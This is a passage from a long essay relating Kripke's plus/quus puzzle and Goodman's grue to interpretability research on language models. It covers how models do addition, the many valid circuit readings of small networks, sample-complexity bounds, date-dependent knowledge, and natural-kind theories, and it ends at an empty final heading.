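Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but last digits do, since they repeat every ten numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three language models (GPT-J 6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models represent a number by its position on a line, which tracks its size, and its positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle.

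They tested whether the models use the helix by replacing activations while a model was working. For example, one can give GPT-J the sum 31 + 25, replace its activations for 31 with the ones the helix formula gives for 42, and check whether its answer moves towards 67. Averaged over many such pairs of sums, the replacement raised the score of the new answer by up to 7.2. Using the model's own activations for the new number raised it by up to 8.3, while a formula with as many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

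Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock. In GPT-J, they found that layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers turn into an answer. They suspect that the combining step uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate it. Any argument against exceptions is therefore incomplete, because the combining step is where a network would have to treat 68 and 57 differently from other pairs.

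Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but reached a different conclusion. They think the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each belonging to one or more units. One unit in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range, including the right one, 158. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model reaches its answer through the combined effect of these rules, since no single rule picks it out.

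In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 3,200 most important units for each of the four operations and matched 91% of them to at least one rule. A match required an overlap of only about 60% between the inputs that activated the unit most and the inputs the rule covered. Switching units off provided stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

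The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers could be taking its input from the circle that repeats every 2 numbers. Rules that each allow many answers but together allow only one are also close to what McCracken and colleagues describe. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the circles are part of the explanation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods running side by side. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the term "principled understanding" for cases where a model replaces memorized facts with a compact mechanism that connects them, and argue that cruder heuristics usually survive alongside that mechanism.

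The accounts do differ on what an exception requires. If one step combines the angles for every pair, an exception needs an additional mechanism, whereas in a bag of heuristics a gap in one heuristic is enough. Nikankin and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active for most problems with an even first number but happens to be inactive for 226 − 68. They also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, slightly more units had rules that covered the problems it got wrong, but those units gave the right answer less support in total.

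GPT-J's results fit this picture, since it got only 80.5% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right. Its answers differ from addition in about 1,950 cases, and nobody has found a separate mechanism for each. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they represent a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time needs a different method, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also expect that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

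### 45,543 readings of one network

So far we have assumed that good enough tests would reveal which mechanism a network has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by taking a tiny network and listing every explanation of it that passes the field's usual tests. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), the function that separated grue gems from bleen ones.

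They began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute the function without the rest, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepted a reading only if it always agreed with the unit's activations and with the readings of the units that fed into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable readings each, or 45,543 in total.

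One unit can have several readings, each correct for every input. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 0.7.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed, for instance, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They chose two algorithms and searched for places where changing the network's activations had exactly the effect that one of them predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

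Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

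Some of this variety may exist in the network itself. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can contain more than one copy of an algorithm, so both explanations may be correct. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and it would be a mistake to single out one of them as the true mechanism.

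The network also computes XOR on all 45,543 readings, but the readings differ in what its units represent at the intermediate steps. This counts against the idea that the mechanism would determine a feature's content, because the same unit can be read as AND or OR, and no further run of the network will show that one reading is mistaken. It is much less of a problem for predicting the network's outputs, as long as every surviving explanation gives the same prediction.

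### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem for tests that change a network's activations. These tests are supposed to show that part of the network holds a value that an algorithm computes along the way. Researchers run the network on one input, replace that part's activations with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Since a value is often spread over many units, they usually first apply a mathematical map that rearranges a layer's activations so that the value ends up in one place.

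Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task passes the test in any network that performs the task. They make four more assumptions. It must be possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order. These assumptions are roughly true of many real networks.

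The theorem holds because a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from the pattern and assign it whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the map can supply new activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The match is therefore mostly evidence about the map, with very little bearing on how the network works.

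Experiments confirmed that such maps exist in practice. In one task, a language model is given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name Juana. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that solves this by checking the order of the names. With a powerful map, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

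The theorem also threatens the argument about exceptions. An algorithm could compute a sum with a quus-like exception, check whether the exception applied, and correct the answer if it did. Its outputs would be the same as those of ordinary addition. If any map is allowed, researchers could find this algorithm, including the part that holds the quus-like sum, in any sufficiently large network that adds. They would then learn nothing from looking for an exception's machinery in such a network, because they could always find it.

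### Which explanations to allow

One remedy, which many researchers adopt, is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activations but cannot bend them. When Sutter and colleagues did this, the algorithm for Juana and Kristi no longer matched the random models, and in the largest Pythia model they tested, the match improved as the model learned the task. We would expect these results from a test that measured something in the network. Sutter and colleagues find them suggestive, but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into a formal reason for preferring linear maps. Other researchers have found information that networks do not seem to store linearly, and a linear test would miss it.

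The restriction would not have helped Méloux and colleagues either, because their 45,543 readings used nothing more complicated than cut-off points on single units. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained after this step, and they question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

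They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, including some that account for the parts it leaves out. The network that adds modulo 113 shows why this helps. Nanda and colleagues found its frequencies by analysing the weights directly, without training a map to look for them. The same five frequencies appeared in the activations and the final scores, and removing everything else did not harm the network's performance. A lookup table hidden in a map would not explain that agreement. But several tests can still leave more than one explanation, and researchers needed new measurements to tell the Clock from the Pizza.

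We can also judge an explanation only by its predictions. Méloux and colleagues call this the pragmatic stance, on which it does not matter how many explanations pass, as long as the one in use lets people predict and control the network. This stance rules out some of the empty matches. Sutter and colleagues trained a powerful map on sentences with one set of names, and it matched poorly on sentences with other names. The same kind of map had matched perfectly when the names were familiar and only the sentences were new. Someone who tested only familiar names would have accepted the map, so the pragmatic stance still needs a way to decide which new inputs to try.

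Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence about a network picks out a group of explanations that can't be told apart by the methods used so far, and that a new method may shrink the group. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. They recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence leaves open and which interventions they used to rule out others.

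This seems the right way to use a mechanism to choose between concepts, because it does not require a unique explanation. If a network might be using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and both add correctly on every pair, then the network is adding in either case. The choice stays open only when the remaining explanations disagree about some untested input.

This gives a reason to dismiss the most contrived labels for a language model's features. A feature could stay inactive on Labradors born after next Tuesday only if something in the network tracked both breed and date of birth, and affected the feature only when the two occurred together. Researchers can look for that with a restricted set of maps, and will probably not find it. But something in the autoencoder's weights must keep the "mathematics" feature that leaves out algebra inactive on algebra, so a search there could find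 the exception before anyone tested a text about algebra. A feature can also miss a dog just because a text describes it in an unusual way. That kind of gap, like GPT-J's wrong sums, needs no separate mechanism, so a search for extra parts would not reveal it.

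## Do the training data decide between the candidates?

A gap that needs no separate mechanism shows up only when someone runs an input that falls into it, so it would help to know how many inputs are enough. Training raises a similar problem, because the network has to form its features from a finite set of examples. Learning theory offers an answer to both problems, but the answer depends on where the examples come from.

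### How many examples are enough

Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, proves Valiant's theorem, the result Aaronson uses to defend Occam's razor. If a learner picks any hypothesis on its list that fits all the examples, the number of examples m has to satisfy

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of hypotheses on the list, ε is the share of further cases the learner is willing to get wrong, and δ is the risk it accepts of an unlucky sample.

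The proof starts with a single bad hypothesis, one that is wrong about more than a share ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The list contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits every example is less than |H| × e^(−εm). The formula gives the number of examples that brings this bound down to δ.

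For a list of 2^20 hypotheses, a permitted error of 1% and 95% confidence, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00, so the learner needs 16.86 / 0.01, or about 1,686 examples. Doubling the list adds only about 69 examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples needed.

If a researcher has written a label and only wants to check it, the list has one entry, ln|H| is zero, and 300 random inputs without a failure give the same guarantee. The researcher must write the label before seeing those inputs and must draw them at random rather than use the snippets that activate the feature most strongly. Even then, a 1% error rate can be large for a feature that is rarely active. If the feature is active on 50 of every 10,000 snippets, a label that matches no snippets is wrong on only 0.5% of them.

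For neural networks, the list of candidates is usually too long for the theorem to help. A network with a million 16-bit weights can compute up to 2^16,000,000 functions, and for that many the formula requires about 1.1 billion examples. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that neural networks can approximate almost any function, so without a suitable bias, fitting the training data guarantees nothing about other inputs.

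### Cases the sample seldom contains

Aaronson's main reservation about the theorem was that it covers only cases from the same source as the examples, so its guarantee does not rule out grue. For a network, that source is the training distribution, which is the range of inputs the training examples are drawn from and how often each input occurs.

The examples can also fail to rule out an unintended concept that differs from the intended one only in rare cases. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a Labrador. The concepts "dogs" and "dogs except Labradors" then differ on only 0.01% of images, far less than the permitted 1%, and there is an 84% chance that none of the 1,686 examples shows a Labrador. A learner that ends up with the second concept still meets the guarantee, but it would misclassify every dog in a kennel of Labradors.

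Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the finite history of use in Kripke's argument. Someone might reply to the sceptic that a model can learn the probabilities of its training distribution very well and apply them to any number of new inputs. Barman and colleagues answer that this works only if the new inputs follow the same distribution, and the sceptic can ask what justifies assuming that. More data of the same kind does not answer the sceptic, though it tightens the guarantee about new inputs for anyone who grants the assumption.

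### Constant companionship

While studying Carnap's *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), Goodman found another limit on what examples can show. Carnap wanted to recover properties such as colours using only facts about which momentary experiences are partly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with two sets of six coloured bars that differ only in bar E. Two bars count as partly alike if they share a colour.

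| Bar | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | green, black | green, black |
| B | black | black |
| C | black, red | black, red |
| D | red | red |
| E | green | green, black |
| F | green, black, red | green, black, red |

Carnap's rule is to form the largest groups in which every bar is partly like every other. For the first set, this gives {A, B, C, F}, {A, E, F} and {C, D, F}, which are exactly the black bars, the green bars and the red bars. So the rule recovers all three colours without any information about colour.

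For the second set, the rule gives only {A, B, C, E, F} and {C, D, F}. The green bars A, E and F are still alike, but B and C are now partly like all of them, because every green bar is also black. The rule therefore puts all five in one group, and green gets no group of its own. Goodman called this the difficulty of constant companionship.

A learner who also gets verdicts can rule out more candidates. If someone says that the concept covers A, E and F but not B, C or D, the learner can reject "black", which would cover B. But "green" and "both green and black" fit all six verdicts. A verdict on one bar that is green all over would distinguish them, while verdicts on a thousand more bars that are both green and black would not.

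Every green gem in the gemologist's notebook was also examined before t, and no gem available before t can separate the two properties. Training data contain many less exotic pairs of properties that always occur together. If every photograph of a wolf in a collection also shows snow, a network will do as well on those photographs with a feature for wolves in snow as with a feature for wolves.

The encyclopedia describes a second difficulty, "imperfect community", which leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose one bar is green and black, another is black and red, and a third is green and red. Any two of them share a colour, so Carnap's rule groups them together, but no colour is common to all three. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly could be related in the same way. A language model that has to describe them in one sentence will then tend to name a property that they don't all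 share.

### The size principle

So far, an example has either fit a hypothesis or counted against it, and all the hypotheses that fit have done equally well. When the examples are drawn at random from the concept, the cases that don't appear are evidence too. Tenenbaum studied this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* with a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts and must judge which others it would accept.

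After seeing only 16, the eight players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 rated somewhat higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted the powers of two and nothing else, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit those four examples.

Tenenbaum explains this with the size principle. Let |h| be how many numbers a hypothesis h covers. If the program picks its examples at random from those numbers, the probability of n particular examples is

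P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|^n

as long as h covers them all, and zero otherwise. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. The first example therefore favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Two examples favour them by 69 to 1, and four by about 4,800 to 1. If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be a remarkable coincidence for four random ones all to be powers of two.

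The size principle gives a learner a reason to prefer a narrower concept without seeing a case that falls outside it. This helps to explain how children can learn what "dog" covers even though adults rarely point out things that are not dogs. It also explains how people can learn so quickly from so few examples, which counting the hypotheses that fit the examples cannot explain. When Tenenbaum removed the size principle from a model of the players' judgements, the model explained 74% of the variation, down from 91%.

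The principle also favours hypotheses with exceptions. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so the four examples roughly double its probability relative to "powers of two". Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which covers only the four numbers in the sample, so its relative probability rises about fivefold. By this measure, the best hypothesis is always that the concept covers only the examples.

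Only the prior prevents that conclusion. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses: 5,050 unbroken runs of numbers and 33 familiar mathematical properties. No set with an arbitrary exception is on the list, so all such sets have a prior of zero. A prior based on description length would be less strict but have much the same effect here, since a factor of two offsets only one extra bit, and encoding "except 32" surely takes more than one.

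The evidence for an exception grows as more examples appear without the missing case. After 50 random examples without a 32, the factor in favour of "powers of two except 32" is about 9,100, which could outweigh a low prior but not a prior of zero.

### Random draws from what?

The size principle works well for numbers, but it gives no reason to prefer green to grue. It requires examples drawn at random from everything the concept covers, and the gemologist can draw only from things examined before t. Among those, the green things and the grue things are the same, so neither concept is narrower. If someone could draw at random from all grue things, including those not examined before t, blue ones would soon appear.

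Researchers who label features by their strongest activations also break the requirement. Suppose a feature is active on texts about animals, and a third of those texts are about dogs. The chance that 20 random activating texts would all be about dogs is about 1 in 3.5 billion, so a researcher who saw such a sample could safely conclude that the feature is narrower than "animals". But the 20 texts with the highest activations might all be about dogs just because dogs activate the feature more strongly than other animals do. A random sample of all the activating texts would be better evidence, even if its texts looked less striking.

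### Choosing a contrasting example

Examples can be drawn at random, but *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, lists two other ways to get them. The learner can ask about particular cases, or a teacher can pick the cases. The right question can replace a great many random examples.

Quus is one of a family of functions that differ only in their cut-off, k. Each adds two numbers when both are below k and gives 5 otherwise. If k can be any whole number from 1 to 1,048,576, there are 2^20 such functions, and the last of them matches ordinary addition for numbers below 1,048,576. The answer to 524,288 + 524,288 shows whether k is in the lower or upper half of the range. Each further question can halve what remains, so 20 questions are enough to leave only one function. If the sums are chosen at random instead, the formula requires 1,686 of them to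 guarantee at least a 95% chance that the learner's error is no more than 1%.

Contrasting examples are equally efficient for features. To test whether a feature leaves out Labradors, a researcher can take a text about a poodle that activates the feature, change only the breed to Labrador, and run it again. This takes two inputs, whereas random sampling might take 10,000 to turn up a Labrador. Keeping the rest of the text the same also separates the effect of the breed from that of topics that often appear with Labradors, such as gun dogs and ponds.

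This only works if somebody has already thought of the rival concept. The 20 questions about sums would never uncover a function that goes wrong only at 68 + 57, because that function isn't on the list. A random sample tests any particular suspicion less efficiently, but it can expose an error nobody suspected.

### Concepts with a date in them

Some ordinary concepts change at a certain date, and language models learn them, though few researchers would bother to test for such a change. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and the right answer to "Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune in?" changed from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu to Ho Chi Minh City.

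Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 language models about the change and found at least 20 that knew of it. Most of these still used the old map unless something in the question prompted them to use the new one. Asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the same question began with "as of" and a date after the reform, six of the 20 gave only the new province every time. When the date was January 2025, nine of the 11 models tested that way gave the old province in at least 88% of their answers. These models had learned both maps, and the date determined which one they used.

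Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found something similar when they tested four smaller models on facts about who holds an office. In cases where a model preferred the former holder but could also produce the current one, adding a date to the question recovered the current holder 61–81% of the time.

Phan and Nguyen also asked about places that had stayed in the same province. This contrasting test exposed errors that questions about the merged provinces could not have revealed. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some of these unchanged places in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on them fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. The models seem to have learned, in part, to give a different province when the date is later, whether or not the province had changed.

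Researchers can also produce date-dependent behaviour deliberately. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models whose performance depended on the year marked on a task. Training on one year's tasks improved performance for that year but left it poor for later years. Anyone who tested such a model only on tasks from its training year would have missed the problem.

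So a network can learn a grue-like predicate. The Vietnamese case differs from Goodman's in an important way, because the data contained information about both sides of the date. The National Assembly adopted the new map on June 12, 2025, and the press reported it weeks before it took effect, so even a text written before the change could describe what would happen after it. The gemologist has no such announcement about emeralds. For an interpreter, then, a date clause deserves a low prior unless the data mention a change.

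### What an interpreter can learn from the data

Someone who has the training data can look for such hints directly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there". The most likely continuation is "was" or "were" for early years and "is", "are" or "will" for later ones. In 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the switch occurred an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

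The training data of the OLMo 2 models are public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the switch with the data. They sampled the data from each of the two stages of training and counted how often the exact phrase came before each tense. The table gives the year of the switch in these counts and in two sizes of the model.

| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
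| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |

A researcher with only the data could therefore have predicted the models' behaviour to within two years. But the prediction depends on what the researcher counts. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses anywhere in the same sentence, they got 2017 for the first stage, four or five years too early.

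The data were less informative about another sense of "the current year", the year a model gives when asked. Before their training as assistants, the OLMo 2 models gave varying answers, and the average did not consistently match the most frequent year in the data. They settled on 2023 only when they trained on example conversations, in which 2023 was the most frequent year. After this training, telling models in a system prompt that it was some other year changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases, but made them switch tense at that year in only 1.7%. A researcher who found a feature that helps to choose the tense and labelled it "the current year" would probably mispredict the model's answer when someone asks for the date.

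The data can also show whether training put any pressure on the network to separate two candidates. Take the feature that is active on cats and porcelain cats. If the training set contains many pictures of porcelain cats, with captions that call them ornaments, a network that confused the two would have made errors that training tends to remove. This counts against the hypothesis that the network as a whole can't tell them apart, though some other feature may do the separating. If the set contains no porcelain cats, the captions provide no evidence either way, and how the network responds to one will depend on its other biases.

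Similar reasoning applies to Labradors born after next Tuesday. No existing training set contains a picture of one or, presumably, any text stating that they will not count as dogs, so training cannot have rewarded a feature for leaving them out. This is a good reason to dismiss the exception, and it does not depend on the length of the exception's description or on a search through the weights. But it requires access to the training data, which companies rarely publish for their strongest models.

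This argument rules out only exceptions that a network has learned from its data. The plain Qwen model did not learn to fail at 21 digits from the 50,000 sums that Barman and colleagues gave it, which were all correct. Only the lengths of those sums indicated where the failures would start. The interpreter can tell from a training set which kinds of input it leaves out, and so which to test first, but not what the network will do with them.

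## Are some concepts more natural, and do people and networks share them?

How a learner treats an unfamiliar input depends on which familiar inputs it considers similar. People expect the first emerald examined after t to be green, like the ones in the gemologist's notebook. W. V. Quine thought evolution gave us a sense of similarity that suits the world. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of who is looking, and Peter Gärdenfors held that usable concepts have a certain shape. If any of them is right, a network trained on data from the same world might learn much the same concepts as people.

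### Quine's sense of similarity

Goodman's appeal to entrenchment left open the possibility that people use "green" only by historical accident. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts Quine's 1969 answer that evolution shaped our senses to respond to certain properties because tracking them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors, while recognising grue things was not. This gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity, though further evidence could overturn it.

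Quine's account explains the low prior on grue without relying on how people have talked. But all our ancestors lived before t, so selection could not have favoured them over creatures to whom grue things looked alike. The natural reply is that a grue detector needs a clock as well as an eye, and evolution rarely produces equipment that uses energy but does nothing for millions of years. That seems right, but it relies on biology, which rests on inductions. Quine accepted this, and he liked Otto Neurath's comparison of science to a ship that its sailors must repair at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

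Quine also thought our sense of similarity was only a starting point. Whales look like fish, and zoologists had to learn to ignore this resemblance. Quine expected scientists to gradually give up the "muddy old notion of kind or similarity" as their science matured, and to keep the predicates their best theories used.

### Worse by a disjunction

Lewis wanted a kind of naturalness that did not depend on anyone's senses. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that things that share a natural property objectively resemble one another. Having a unit of electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Green is much less natural, and grue is less natural still. Lewis also needed natural properties for other purposes, including his account of laws of nature, so he did not invent them to rule out grue.

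Lewis then applied the idea to quus. The naive reply to Kripke's sceptic is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding (computing quus) means doing something different. Lewis thought this reply was correct but needed support from a theory of properties on which instances of adding really are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. Neither is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it involves giving either the sum or 5, depending on the case. This makes it a less eligible meaning.

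On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Jones means whatever the best interpretation of him assigns to his words. An interpretation has to fit how Jones uses "plus" and how he is disposed to use it. Addition and countless versions of quus all fit. The best of these interpretations is the one that assigns the most natural meanings, so Jones means addition.

On this view, naturalness helps make it the case that Jones means addition, rather than just being evidence of what Jones means. Kripke's complaint that simplicity can only help people guess at a fact therefore does not apply. Lewis can also allow that the courier's clerk means a rule with a flat charge of 5 euros. His argument applies only when nothing in the speaker amounts to an intention to treat different cases differently, and the clerk who has read the price list has such an intention.

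Paul Boghossian objected in 2015 that naturalness may not extend to mathematics, because he could see no obvious notion of it that covers both properties and functions. Two electrons resemble each other in their charge, and this helps to explain what they do. It is much less clear how the step from 2 and 2 to 4 resembles the step from 68 and 57 to 125. Lewis can't measure a function's naturalness just by counting the clauses in its definition, because speakers who grew up with Kowalenko's quus and quinus would define addition with a disjunction.

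Another objection concerns how speakers know what they mean. Jones can tell straight away that 125 fits what he means by "plus", without surveying the available functions to work out which is most natural. We also normally take people's word for what they mean but not for the structure of reality, even though on Lewis's view what they mean depends on that structure. A defender might reply that people knew which glasses held water long before anyone had heard of H2O, so someone can know a fact without knowing what makes it true. This explains how Jones could be right without doing any metaphysics, but not why he should have more authority about his own meaning than an equally well-informed observer.

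The encyclopedia adds that Lewis's view seems to give speakers almost no role in choosing what their words stand for. This seems to me the less serious worry, because Jones's use of "plus" still rules out subtraction, multiplication and nearly everything else.

### Regularity in the ordinary sense

In a 2023 book, James Shaw keeps Lewis's idea but drops the metaphysics. He argues that we mean addition by "plus" because addition is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of the word's clearly good applications. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, as people do when they describe wallpaper or a heartbeat.

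This avoids Boghossian's objection, because people call number patterns regular as readily as they call wallpaper regular. It also makes Jones's knowledge of what he means less mysterious, since he already has the everyday notion of regularity. But Shaw can no longer say that addition is privileged independently of how we think. The people who grew up with quus and quinus may find quus regular. Shaw could answer that they don't have our notion of regularity, and that only ours matters for what *we* mean. But the sceptic can then reinterpret "regular" in the same way as "count".

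### One example that fixes a whole function

For some functions, mathematics can define exactly what "going on in the same way" means. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) does this for functions that turn one list into another. It begins with a function that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. This example fits reversal, which would turn [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2], but it also fits a quus-like function that reverses lists of two and leaves [2, 4, 3] as it is.

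Their condition concerns removing elements from a list. Let φ be any yes-or-no test, such as "is even", and let filter φ keep only the elements that pass it. A function f is filter-equivariant if, for every test φ and every list,

f(filter φ (list)) = filter φ (f(list))

In other words, removing elements before applying the function gives the same result as removing them afterward. The quus-like function doesn't meet this condition. Removing the 4 from [2, 4, 3] leaves [2, 3], which the function turns into [3, 2]. Applying the function first gives [2, 4, 3], and removing the 4 then leaves [2, 3].

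A further condition, map equivariance, requires that replacing the elements before applying the function give the same result as replacing them afterwards. A function that turns [2, 3] into [3, 2] must then also reverse [2, 4] and [4, 3]. Together, the two conditions determine the function's output for [2, 4, 3].

| Element removed | What is left | Output for that list | Order in the full output |
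|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | [2, 3] | [3, 2] | 3 before 2 |
| 3 | [2, 4] | [4, 2] | 4 before 2 |
| 2 | [4, 3] | [3, 4] | 3 before 4 |

Only [3, 4, 2] has all three orders. The same method works for lists of any length, so a single example fixes the entire function. Owen Lewis and colleagues show that reversal and the function that changes nothing are the only two functions that meet both conditions and return each element exactly once. Six functions meet both conditions and return each element twice.

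Filter equivariance alone is too weak to exclude some rules with arbitrary exceptions. Sorting a list of numbers satisfies it, but so does a rule that sorts the list and then keeps only five copies of any number that occurs 57 or more times. Filtering removes either all the copies of a number or none, so the exception doesn't violate filter equivariance. Map equivariance excludes this rule, but it also excludes ordinary sorting, because sorting depends on the numbers' values.

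The conditions also exclude some functions that seem regular. One, which the paper calls "triangle", outputs the first element once, the second twice and so on, so [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Removing the 7 before applying triangle gives [3, 5, 5], but removing it afterwards gives [3, 5, 5, 5]. Addition and quus are also excluded, because a filter-equivariant function only outputs values from its input and so can't turn [68, 57] into [125] or [5].

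This symmetry therefore cannot distinguish plus from quus. Owen Lewis and colleagues prove that one example is enough for someone who already knows that the function has the symmetry, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of induction. They point out that a sceptic could question the symmetries themselves. A function might satisfy both conditions for every list of fewer than 57 elements and break them for lists of 57 or more, and no collection of shorter lists would reveal this.

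### Concepts as convex regions

Gärdenfors requires concepts to be convex regions in a space of qualities, so anything between two things that fall under a concept also falls under it. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) lists the supposed benefits of convexity, including learning from few examples and understanding other people. If green is convex, a child who knows that a lime and a spruce are both green can infer that every shade in between is green too. Two children who saw different examples will also agree wherever the regions between their examples overlap.

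Grue fails the test on a chart of hue against date of first examination. A green emerald first examined in 2090 is grue, and so is a blue sapphire first examined in 2110. The point halfway between them represents a turquoise stone first examined in 2100, which is neither green nor blue and therefore not grue.

A grue speaker would draw the chart with an axis running from grue to bleen, and on that chart green would have the gap. Convexity therefore helps only after something else has settled the dimensions, such as Quine's evolved senses or the direct measurements that Scorzato relies on. Even then, convexity doesn't determine where a concept stops. If the lime and the spruce are both green, so are the shades between them, but a shade slightly bluer than either may or may not be. Convexity may also permit "dogs except Labradors", because if Labradors are at the edge of the region for dogs,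 what remains without them can still be convex. If they are in the middle, leaving them out makes a hole.

A network has its own space, in which each input's position is given by the list of activations it produces. Tětková and colleagues measured how convex the regions for labelled categories are in networks that process images, sound, text, human movement and medical scans. They found approximate convexity in all five, and further training on the categories generally increased it. This is encouraging for people who label features, because it suggests that many human categories form coherent regions inside networks. But the researchers chose the categories, and a region can be convex even if the network doesn't use its boundary for anything.

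### The Platonic hypothesis

A more ambitious proposal, made by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world, and better networks recover more of that world. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so the more tasks a network can do, the fewer representations it could be using.

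If they are right, the concepts that networks arrive at are natural in some way that does not come from the history of English or the needs of our ancestors.

Huh and colleagues' main measure compares which items an image network and a language model treat as similar. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image network placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten others that the language model placed nearest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher with image networks, even though the language models had trained only on text. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

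### What survives correction

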